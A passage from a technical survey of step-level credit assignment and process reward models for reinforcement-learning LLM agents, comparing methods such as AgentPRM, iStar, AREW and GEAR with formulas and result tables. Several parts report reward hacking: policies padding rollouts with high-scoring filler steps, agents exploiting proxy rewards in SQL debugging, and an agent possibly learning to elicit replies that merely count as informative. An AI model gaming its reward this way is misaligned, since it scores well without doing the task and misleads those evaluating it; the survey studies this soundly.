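Hard labels with $N=4$ matched human labels on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Larger values of $N$ lowered accuracy because they produced more false positives. If a continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the hard label is positive with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows whenever $p > 0$. In the earlier shopping example, the agent succeeds 20% of the time after the wrong click and 30% after the right one. With eight continuations, the wrong click would get a positive label 83% of the time and the right click 94%. With sixteen, the figures are 97% and almost 100%.

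Soft labels don't saturate in this way, and in *Math-Shepherd* they came closer to the human labels as $N$ grew. But reward models trained on soft labels ranked solutions no better than those trained on hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues used hard labels with $N=8$ for about 440,000 solutions.

### From the value of a state to progress over a step

The success rate measured after a step estimates $V(s_{t+1})$, the value of the position the step led to. A pointless step in a promising position therefore scores high, and a very good step in a bad position scores low.

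Subtracting the success rate before the step fixes this. If the environment's response is fully determined by the action and the only reward comes at the end, then $Q(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})$, and

$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)=A(s_t,a_t).$$

A step's advantage is the change in value over that step. In the shopping example, both clicks lead to positions with a positive value, but only the correct click raises the value.

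*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) turns this comparison into a yes-or-no label. A step is positive if the success rate after it is at least $\epsilon$ times the rate before it. For a first step, or when the previous rate is zero, the rate after the step must be at least 0.5. With eight continuations at each point, $\epsilon=0.9$ accepts steps that maintain or raise the rate, while $\epsilon=1.1$ accepts only steps that raise it. The stricter rule did worse, which fits the idea that many useful steps preserve the chance of success without raising it.

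A manual check of 450 of these labels led to 46 corrections, or about 10%. The labels could be much noisier where steps have small effects. If a step leaves the chance of success unchanged at 25%, two independent sets of eight continuations would give it a negative label about 47% of the time under the looser rule.

The argument for scoring the change comes from *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). It holds that process rewards should measure advantages and not absolute $Q$-values, because this gives a better balance between exploring new routes and exploiting known ones, both in search and in reinforcement learning. It also recommends measuring the advantage under a separate "prover" policy $\mu$, so that the policy $\pi$ learns from

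$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

The baseline result from the first section explains why $\mu$ should differ from $\pi$. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ doesn't change the expected gradient, so with $\mu=\pi$ the extra term would only multiply the gradient by $1+\alpha$. A different policy can add information about which steps are worth building on, but it must be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that always fails assigns every step an advantage of zero, and so does one that can recover from any mistake.

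*Rewarding Progress* illustrates this with a toy task in which the policy must produce a hidden sequence. With a well-chosen prover, a mediocre starting policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations. However, the experiment used the true values of $Q^\pi$ and $A^\mu$, so the result doesn't account for the errors a learned scorer would make.

### What went wrong when the scores became rewards

*Math-Shepherd* did get improvements from step rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues compared PPO with a reward at the end of each reasoning step to PPO with a single score from an outcome reward model. Step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while the outcome score raised it to 81.8%. On competition problems, step rewards raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, and the outcome score raised it to 31.3%. About a third of each gain over the starting model came from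 using step rewards instead of the outcome score.

In the same experiments, the process reward model was better than a majority vote at choosing among solutions to competition problems before the policy was trained (37.3% against 35.1%), but worse afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

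The DeepSeek-AI team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts at training a reasoning model. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labels do not scale.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task. Retraining the reward model to keep up costs more computation and complicates the pipeline.

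The team still found process reward models useful for reranking answers and guiding search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the resources they required.

Defining a step is much less of a problem for agents, since an action and the observation that follows form a natural unit. The other objections still apply. Asking an untrained model for verdicts, as DM-PRM does, avoids retraining, but the verdicts may still be wrong and exploitable. Hand-written rewards have similar problems. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to work with databases, found that hand-designed proxy rewards led to reward hacking when the agents debugged SQL queries. Its final training stage uses no process-level rewards.

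Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of the hacking to the way standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of a rollout, which lets a policy gain by producing more steps that score well. For example, three sound steps scoring 0.95 each total 2.85, while nine harmless restatements at 0.8 and one serious mistake at 0.1 total 7.3. If most scores are negative, the policy gains by stopping early instead.

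People who use process reward models to rank finished solutions usually avoid this sum. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, and Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest step score. Both rules would rank the short solution in the example higher.

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, brings the minimum into training. It reweights each step score $r_t$ before the usual summation:

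$$r_t^*=\frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_t .$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and $T=0.1$, the new rewards are about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002, which sum to roughly the lowest score. Extra steps no longer raise the total. The credit is still coarse, because the sound first step gets the same future return, 0.20, as the weak second step.

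In experiments with three base models, training with summed step rewards collapsed almost at the start. PURE matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. A small amount of outcome reward therefore helped even after PURE had removed the incentive to add reasoning steps.

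### When outcome data are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder than learning from step rewards. Its main theorem is that learning from outcomes requires more samples by at most a factor polynomial in the rollout length. In essence, a learner can look for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then use them as if they were step labels.

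The result depends on several assumptions. Learning takes place from a fixed dataset of rollouts. The total reward is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the state and the action. The set of reward functions that the learner considers contains the true one. Finally, the data must cover whatever a good policy would do, in the sense that

$$C=\max_{\pi,t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

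is not too large. Here $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$, under a candidate policy in the numerator and in the data in the denominator.

Coverage is a strong assumption for language-model agents. If the state includes the full history, as it does in the agent's prompt, two rollouts that differ once never share a state again. If a good policy always takes an action that the data contain half the time, then after 30 steps it is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as likely to reach its current state as the policy that generated the data. This ratio can be far smaller if the state omits the history and positions recur, as they often do in ALFWorld and WebShop.

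The theorem also concerns how much information the data contain, and GRPO may extract that information slowly. A polynomial factor can still be large at fifty steps. The result weakens the claim that step labels are necessary in principle but leaves open whether they save rollouts in practice.

A second result in the same paper supports rewarding progress. For any fixed policy $\mu$, with $J$ as the expected outcome reward,

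$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

$J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on the policy in training. Maximising the summed advantages of $\mu$ therefore also maximises the outcome.

Summed values have no such guarantee. In the shopping example, an agent could click the right item, go back to the results and repeat. If its reward were the value after each step, every cycle would add $0.30+0.25=0.55$ without bringing it closer to a purchase. If the reward were the change in value, a cycle would add $0.05-0.05=0$. The changes cancel even when a learned value function is inaccurate, as long as the reward is always the difference between two successive outputs of the same function. Scores from a model that rates each step directly are not guaranteed to cancel.

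### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, applied these ideas to agents. They argue that an agent's actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. A poor click on a web page, for instance, is easy to undo with the back button. Their model therefore learns to estimate both the chance of eventual success after a step, which they call promise, and the change in that chance since the previous step, which they call progress.

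One network $M$ predicts both. With $M_t$ as its output after step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ as the training label, the loss averages

$$\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2+\beta\Big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\Big]^2$$

over steps, with $\beta=1$. A network that fitted the labels perfectly would make both terms zero, so the progress term doesn't introduce a new target. It changes which errors matter. If the network overestimates every step of a rollout by 0.2, the progress term is zero. If it is 0.2 too high on one step and 0.2 too low on the next, the term is 0.16. The errors it penalises are the ones that would distort a comparison between neighbouring steps.

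Xi and colleagues illustrate progress with a web agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page is necessary, even though it takes the agent away from the page it wants. The example is a good argument against scoring steps by how close they seem to bring the agent to its goal. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would already account for the detour.

The labels need no extra continuations. AgentPRM computes them from complete rollouts with generalized advantage estimation, using its own predictions in place of the critic's:

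$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma M_t-M_{t-1},\qquad \hat Q_t=M_{t-1}+\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\delta_{t+k}.$$

The label for the final step is the outcome reward. Xi and colleagues set $\lambda=0.95$, so the labels for earlier steps also depend heavily on how the rollout ended.

AgentPRM was tested mainly as a guide for search. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the search keeps the partial rollouts with the highest scores. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent with the widest search, which keeps eight candidates and expands each into eight. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft recipes. The process value model in the comparison is trained with the rollout's reward as the label for every step.

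| Model guiding the search | WebShop success | BabyAI reward | TextCraft success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Process value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each environment had 100 test tasks or fewer, so the small difference in BabyAI means little. On WebShop, the search was widened from two candidates to four and then eight, which optimises harder against the reward model. AgentPRM rose from 61.0% to 72.5% and then 76.0%, while the process value model rose from 50.5% to 59.0% and then fell to 54.5%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent, the outcome reward model fell from 19.5% to 8.0%, probably because a wider search finds more actions that the model overrates.

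Removing the progress term lowered performance with every sampling strategy. Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with hard labels from 16 continuations per step. In WebShop, the hard labels required 1.9 times as many sampled tokens and led to 70.5% success, against 76.0% for AgentPRM. As calculated earlier, hard labels from that many continuations are almost always positive unless success is very unlikely, so soft labels might have been a stronger baseline.

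AgentPRM also did better than the other reward models when Xi and colleagues used them to train agents with PPO in BabyAI and TextCraft. They used only the final step's score as the reward for the whole rollout, so the experiment shows that AgentPRM can judge finished rollouts well enough to train on, but it didn't test step-level credit.

### iStar: step rewards from comparing whole rollouts

iStar, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, does use step scores for credit, and it keeps the outcome advantage alongside them. It needs neither step labels nor extra rollouts. Its process reward model is a second language model $\pi_\phi$, normally a copy of the starting policy. The reward for a step compares how probable the agent's output is under the two models:

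$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)} .$$

Here $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ are the observations so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollout. The output $a_t$ includes the agent's written reasoning as well as its action.

The second model learns from pairs of rollouts of the same task, one better ($+$) and one worse ($-$). Its loss is a multi-step form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on preferred and rejected outputs:

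$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{+}-\sum_t r_t^{-}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training raises the total step reward of the better rollout above that of the worse one. The second model and the policy take turns, so the second model keeps learning from the agent's current behaviour. This addresses the problem of an outdated reward model that appeared in *Math-Shepherd*.

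An idealised case shows what the step rewards could measure. Suppose $\pi_\phi$ ended up behaving like the old policy restricted to its successful rollouts. By Bayes' rule, it would choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)/V(s)$, and the step reward would be

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_t)} .$$

This again measures progress, as a ratio of success chances. With iStar's $\beta=0.05$, the right click in the shopping example would get $0.05\ln(0.30/0.25)\approx+0.009$ and the wrong click about −0.011.

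In practice, training uses only eight rollouts per task, and the loss depends only on their totals. For any one pair, the loss gradient pushes up every step of the better rollout with the same weight and pushes down every step of the worse one, so the second model is also trained with uniform credit. It can learn to distinguish between steps only by generalising across many pairs. iStar therefore has no information beyond the outcomes, although its second model can carry what it has learned from one batch to the next.

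The credit for a step then combines the outcome advantage $A^E$ with a normalised step reward:

$$A^S_t=\frac{r_t-\operatorname{mean}(R_s)}{\operatorname{std}(R_s)},\qquad A_t=A^E+\alpha A^S_t .$$

$R_s$ contains all step rewards from all rollouts in the group, and the mixing weight $\alpha$ is 1. iStar compares steps across the whole group, so unlike GiGPO, it also works where states never recur.

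The normalisation also matters when all eight rollouts fail. The outcome advantage is then zero, and the group provides no pairs for training the second model. The step credits, which reflect what that model learned from other tasks, still have a standard deviation of 1. The group therefore still produces an update, but one that depends entirely on the learned scores.

An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), described the step rewards as potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It showed that a rollout's step rewards add up to the rollout's underlying utility plus a constant, which doesn't establish that the reward for each step is right. The 2026 version drops the shaping claim and says only that the loss fits a standard preference model in which a rollout's score is the sum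 of its step rewards. Zhang counts policy ratios like this one, and process reward models in general, as predictive proxies unless someone has calibrated them against continuations or interventions.

### iStar's results

Liu and colleagues tested iStar in three environments, WebShop, VisualSokoban and SOTOPIA. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture of a room and pushes boxes onto targets. In SOTOPIA, two agents pursue private goals in conversation. The base models for WebShop and VisualSokoban were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. RLOO is the leave-one-out method, and PRIME is an earlier method that gives implicit rewards to individual tokens. The figures are success rates over three training runs, taking the best validation score.

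| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar added 9.1 points to RLOO in WebShop and 5.4 in VisualSokoban. Its lead over GiGPO in WebShop is smaller than the spread between runs, while the lead in VisualSokoban is clearer. It reached plain RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many updates. The second model adds some computation, but producing rollouts takes most of the time, and iStar's rollouts became shorter.

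The VisualSokoban gain is a little puzzling because the second model there started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which takes only text as input. It doesn't receive the board image, so its scores presumably depend on the agent's written reasoning and chosen moves.

GiGPO doesn't apply to SOTOPIA because conversations rarely repeat a state, and PRIME doesn't because the outcome is a graded judgement from a language model. With Llama-3.1-8B on the hard scenarios, iStar raised GRPO's goal score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 2% and 7% of the GRPO scores. DPO without reinforcement learning reached at most 6.68 in the self-chat test, so preference training alone didn't match GRPO or iStar.

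The ablations come from single training runs:

| Variant | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| With the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| Step rewards merged into the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Rewards for tokens instead of steps | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The learned rewards helped more than the puzzle's own rewards, which add a point for pushing a box onto a target, subtract one for removing it, and subtract 0.1 for every move. The separate step advantage and the use of whole steps as a coarser unit both seem to matter, but the WebShop gaps are probably too large, because the full method's 89.1% in this run is 2.6 points above its average over three runs.

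Liu and colleagues take the weak result for merged rewards as evidence that final success should gate the credit for intermediate steps, but their formula gates it only loosely. In a group with two successes out of eight rollouts, a step in a failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.58. If its step advantage is +1.5, training still makes the step more probable.

The balance between the two terms, set by $\alpha$, also needs tuning. WebShop success was 79.7% with $\alpha=0.5$, 84.4% with 0.8, 89.1% with 1, 85.9% with 1.2 and 78.1% with 2. These are again single runs, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The drops at 0.5 and 2 are larger, and they leave iStar only slightly above RLOO's 76.6%.

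## Right-or-wrong critiques for agents that ask questions: AREW

iStar gets its step rewards from outcomes alone. When an agent has to ask questions, the replies provide more information about each step. If a patient answers "I don't know", the question was probably a poor one, and a simple program can detect this. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, use such signals to mark steps as right or wrong, and add the marks to the outcome advantage. They call the method AREW, short for advantage reweighting.

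The agent starts each task without enough information to solve it. In MediQ, it reads a short case description and questions a simulated patient before choosing among four answers to a medical question. In FloDial, it asks a customer yes-or-no questions to find out what is wrong with a device. In preference estimation, it works out how much a user values different attributes of films by asking which of two films the user prefers. This task has two versions, one that restricts each question to two or three attributes and one in which every question covers all six or eight. Rollouts last at most 8 to 12 turns, depending on the task.

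The agent alternates between asking a question and updating its beliefs. After each reply, it writes down a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis, fault or attribute. The only reward comes at the end and is 0 or 1, except in the version of preference estimation that covers all attributes, where it measures how much closer the estimate has come to the true preferences.

### Information self-locking

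When Zou and colleagues trained agents on outcome rewards alone, the reward often rose while the questions stayed uninformative or got worse. They call this information self-locking. In preference estimation with three attributes per question, only about 5% of the trained agent's questions were informative. Most compared two films where one was at least as good as the other on every attribute in the question, so the user's answer was predictable.

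The cause is a feedback loop between choosing questions and updating beliefs. If the agent doesn't use the replies, good questions barely affect the outcome, so training barely reinforces them. For example, if a good question would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80% when the agent uses the reply, but the agent uses it only one time in ten, the question raises the chance to just 44%. Because the effect is a tenth as large, detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many rollouts. Poor questions leave the agent with little evidence to practise using, so it does better by guessing from the initial description.

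Zou and colleagues tested whether poor belief updating hides the value of good questions. They kept the questions and replies fixed and replaced the agent's belief updates with hand-written rules or a stronger model's updates. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward.

They also replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained agent's score from 41.25% to 30.5%, but the trained agent's only from 61% to 55.5%. (The PPO agent in the results below scored 50.5%, so the trained agent here probably had a different training set-up.) Training added 25 points without any useful replies and just under 20 with them, so all of the improvement could have come from better guesses based on the case description.

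The paper's theory describes the same loop. Let $I$ be how much the agent's questions would teach an ideal reasoner, and $C$ how much the agent's own updates raise its belief in the right answer. When both are low, one training update with a small learning rate $\eta$ improves them by at most about

$$\Delta I\le\eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le\eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants. Weak updating therefore limits how fast the questions can improve. But the limits rise with $I$ and $C$, so they allow exponential growth from a low start. They imply a slow escape rather than a permanent trap. The proof also assumes that harmful changes in belief don't depend on which question the agent asked.

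### From replies to critiques

A critique is +1 for a good step, −1 for a bad one and 0 for no verdict. Fixed rules produce it, and they differ by task:

| Task | Question gets +1 | Question gets −1 | Belief update gets +1 after an informative step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | Each film is better on some attribute in the question | One film is at least as good on all of them, or the question is invalid or a repeat | The estimate moves towards the user's true preferences |
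| MediQ | The patient gives information and the question is new | The patient can't answer, or the question is a repeat | The beliefs move at least as far as they would have after "unknown" |
| FloDial | The customer says yes | The customer can't answer | Confidence in the true fault rises |

In MediQ and FloDial, an update after an uninformative reply should leave the beliefs unchanged.

The question rules need only the question or the reply. The belief rules for preference estimation and FloDial also need the correct answer, which is available during training. MediQ's rule checks the size of the change but not its direction, so an agent that moves confidently towards the wrong diagnosis can still get +1. FloDial gives 0 for a "no", although ruling out a fault can be as useful as confirming one.

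A program that can count the remaining possibilities can grade questions more finely than right or wrong. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), which cites the self-locking result, trains an agent to find a secret number between 1 and 100. The main reward for a question is the share of remaining candidates it eliminates, so asking whether the number is even earns 0.5 the first time and nothing the second. ECHO compares these rewards across rollouts at the same turn, and its agent asked fewer useless questions than one trained with GRPO. The method needs an exact list of candidates, which a medical interview doesn't provide.

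### How a critique changes the advantage

Let $P$ be the number of steps in a rollout with a critique of +1, and $N$ the number with −1. AREW replaces the advantage $A_t$ with

$$\hat A_t=A_t+\lambda u_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}+1/P & \text{if the critique is }+1,\\ -1/N & \text{if it is }-1,\\ 0 & \text{if it is }0.\end{cases}$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is positive. The formula comes from an extra training objective, the average log-probability of the good steps minus that of the bad ones. The gradient of this objective has the form of a policy gradient with $u_t$ in place of the advantage. The corrections in a rollout sum to zero. The outcome reward and the critic's training target stay the same.

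In a failed rollout from the earlier group with two successes in eight, every step has an outcome advantage of −0.58. Suppose two steps get +1, one gets −1 and two get no verdict. With $\lambda=0.4$, the good steps move to −0.38, the bad one moves to −0.98, and the two without a verdict stay at −0.58. If $\lambda$ were 2, the good steps would get +0.42, so training would reinforce them despite the failure. Multiplying the advantage by a positive weight couldn't do this, because it doesn't change the sign.

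Dividing by the counts helps a locked agent. If a rollout contains one good question and nine bad ones, the good one gets a correction of $+\lambda$ and each bad one only $-\lambda/9$. But the objective requires at least one step of each kind, so a rollout in which every critique is negative gets no correction. AREW therefore depends on the agent occasionally doing something right.

### Results

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with PPO. The table gives the average outcome reward on test tasks, times 100.

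| Task | Qwen: PPO | Question critiques | Both kinds | Llama: PPO | Question critiques | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, 3 per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| Preferences, all 6 | 32.0 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
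| MediQ | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

AREW scored higher than PPO in every comparison, though once by only 0.4 points. Adding belief critiques to question critiques helped in 11 of 14 cases. The paper does not report how much scores varied between training runs. Some of the largest gains are in tasks where PPO had hardly learned anything. With all six attributes, for instance, Llama scored 5.7 before training and 6.0 after PPO training.

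The questions improved too. In preference estimation with three attributes, the share of informative questions rose from 5% to 83%. This measure uses the same rule as the critiques, so Zou and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the questions with a separate rubric. GPT-5's scores rose from 0.18 to 0.67. In MediQ, the paper's own measure rose from 0.22 to 0.54, but GPT-5's scores rose only from 0.28 to 0.34. The MediQ agent may partly have learned to get replies that count as informative without asking much better questions.

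Self-locking also occurred with GRPO and a variant called GSPO, and AREW helped with both. GRPO used only three rollouts per task, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups would prevent self-locking. Too small a mixing weight left the agent locked, while too large a weight sped up early learning but often ended in collapse.

The paper also tests AREW on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent solves telecom problems with software tools. In the version without a customer, malformed, invalid and repeated tool calls get −1. Steps that newly match an action expected by the benchmark's evaluator get +1, a far more informative signal than a customer's reply. AREW raised the reward and sharply reduced tool errors.

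When a simulated customer could also carry out repairs, the agent trained with PPO increasingly talked the customer through them instead of using its own tools. This solved some tasks but left the agent weak on tasks that required its own tools. After 70 updates, the average reward was 0.50 with AREW and 0.20 with PPO.

### Wrong critiques

According to the theory, AREW leads to more informative questions than outcome training alone does if its critiques are right more than half the time. Errors count more on steps where the choice of question matters more and where the correction is larger. The result is a first-order approximation and applies to information gained, not task success.

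To test this, Zou and colleagues reversed a random share of the critiques while training Qwen:

| Share reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 3 per question | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 21.3 |

AREW stayed above PPO throughout, which the paper describes as robustness. That seems generous for preference estimation, where reversing 10% of the critiques halved the score. Reversing 20% lowered the score less than reversing 10%, so the variation between runs must be large. At 50%, the critiques contain no information and the theory predicts no benefit, yet the score is 12 points above PPO's, so differences of that size may be luck.

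In another test, Zou and colleagues kept only the last 40% of critiques and filled in the rest with a constant. Filling in +1 hurt more than filling in −1, so false praise seems more harmful than false blame.

They also tried adding the critiques to the reward instead of the advantage. With correct critiques, this scored 73.7 in preference estimation, against 80.3 for AREW. With 20% of the critiques reversed, it scored 32.3, against 65.0 for AREW. In FloDial, the gap was only one to three points. The gap in preference estimation is probably larger because each extra +1 adds to the total reward, whereas in AREW all the good steps of a rollout share a fixed amount. When 30% of the negative critiques were changed to positive, the agent trained with critiques in the reward had 5.9 positively marked tokens for every negative one. AREW's agent had 1.6 and scored higher (30.7 against 23.3).

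### T3: cutting rollouts short

T3, an earlier method from the same group, ends a training rollout once the agent stops making progress. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, argue that a long, useless ending distorts the credit given to good early questions. With $\lambda=1$ in generalized advantage estimation, a good question is penalized if the agent later goes astray and fails.

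The paper derives a condition under which this blame outweighs the credit on average. The condition requires the critic's prediction to fall by more than 1 during the stalled part, which is impossible if predictions stay between 0 and 1. In the paper's measurements, which are better evidence, the advantages of early tokens in failed rollouts drifted downwards, and cutting the rollouts short reduced the drift.

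The stopping rule depends on the task. In a number-guessing game, T3 stops the rollout when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In a puzzle about hidden circuits, it stops after three turns that eliminate no candidates. In preference estimation, it stops when the estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row.

T3 improved 17 of 18 scores across five tasks and three training algorithms, and used up to 34% fewer tokens. It raised PPO's accuracy on the circuit puzzle from 61.7% to 77.8% and GRPO's accuracy in the guessing game from 61.3% to 91.4%. Some of the benefit comes from shorter rollouts alone. Stopping rollouts at random with a 10% chance per step raised the circuit score to 69.0%, almost half of T3's gain, but with a 50% chance the score fell to 13.2%.

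T3 only has to detect a stall, not judge every step. But the steps before the cut still share the credit for the outcome, and the agent never practises recovering from a stall. AREW keeps the whole rollout, so it can reward a good question that comes late.

### GEAR and StepOPSD: comparison with a better-informed copy

GEAR needs no verdict on a step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, compare the agent with a copy of the same model that sees the correct solution. For each token $a_t$ that the agent wrote, they compute

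$$d_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t^{\star})},$$

where $s_t^{\star}$ is the agent's context with the solution added. A large $d_t$ means that the informed copy found the token much less likely. GEAR rescales these gaps to between 0 and 1 within each rollout. A gap above 0.1 starts a segment, which continues until the agent's uncertainty about the next token exceeds 1.5 times its value at the start. All tokens in a segment share the first token's gap. With $k_t$ as the resulting value, the new advantage is

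$$\hat A_t=\Big(\alpha\big[0.5+(0.5-k_t)\operatorname{sign}(A)\big]+1-0.5\alpha\Big)A .$$

With the default $\alpha=0.2$, the multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1. In the group with two successes, tokens in successful rollouts get between +1.56 and +1.91 instead of +1.73, with less credit where the informed copy disagrees. Tokens in failed rollouts get between −0.52 and −0.64, with more blame where it disagrees. If all rollouts fail, every advantage stays at zero, whereas AREW can still separate good steps from bad ones.

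The reported gains are large for such a small adjustment. On ToolSandbox tasks that require several tool calls, GEAR raised GRPO's score from 34.6% to 42.3% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 38.3% to 53.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the paper's mathematics test, the smaller model scored 73.9% with GEAR and 67.6% with GRPO. Using whole tool calls as segments gave only 68.2%, but this is weak evidence against step-level credit because each call's weight came from its first token alone.

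StepOPSD gives the informed copy a successful rollout from the same group instead of the correct solution. Zhang, Lin and Wu (2026), in *StepOPSD*, compute the gap $\Delta$ in the other direction, the copy's log-probability minus the agent's, and set

$$\hat A=(1-\lambda)A+\lambda wA,\qquad w=\operatorname{clip}\big(2\sigma(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\Delta),\,1-c,\,1+c\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the default $\lambda=c=0.2$, this changes an advantage by at most 4% before a rescaling that gives each step the same average change. The mixing weight $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 of up to 150 updates.

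The results are mixed. In ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% with the default settings and 56.3% with $\lambda=0.05$, against 42.1% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.5% with the defaults, about the same as GRPO's 70.0%, and 83.6% with $c=0.05$. Weakening an already tiny correction seems unlikely to add 12 to 14 points, so these differences may largely reflect variation between runs. In search, the larger model's best setting averaged 44.5% over seven datasets (the paper gives 45.7%, which doesn't match its individual scores), against 42.6% for GRPO.

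Neither method was tested on AREW's tasks, where an informed copy could be misleading. A model given the diagnosis may assign a low probability to a good question about symptoms, because the answer would add little. GEAR would then reduce the credit for that question after a success and increase the blame after a failure. The same could happen in ALFWorld when the copy's input shows where the object is but the agent still has to search the drawers.

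## Four labels for each step: TRIAGE

AREW's critiques come from fixed, task-specific rules. TRIAGE, published in June 2026, instead uses a language model as a judge, which gives each step one of four labels. A fixed table, not the judge, converts each label into a number, and training adds that number to the outcome advantage.

### The labels

The judge's instructions define the labels roughly as follows. The examples come from rollouts that annotators labelled by hand.

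| Label | Meaning | Example | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Completes a required part of the task | Taking the butter knife that the task asks for | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Reveals something new without completing anything | Looking into a cabinet for the first time | +0.5 |
| No progress | Changes nothing and reveals nothing | Clicking "Buy" again after the purchase | −0.1 |
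| Regression | Sets the agent back, or repeats an action without learning anything | Opening a kitchen mat's page when the task is to buy a desk | −0.5 |

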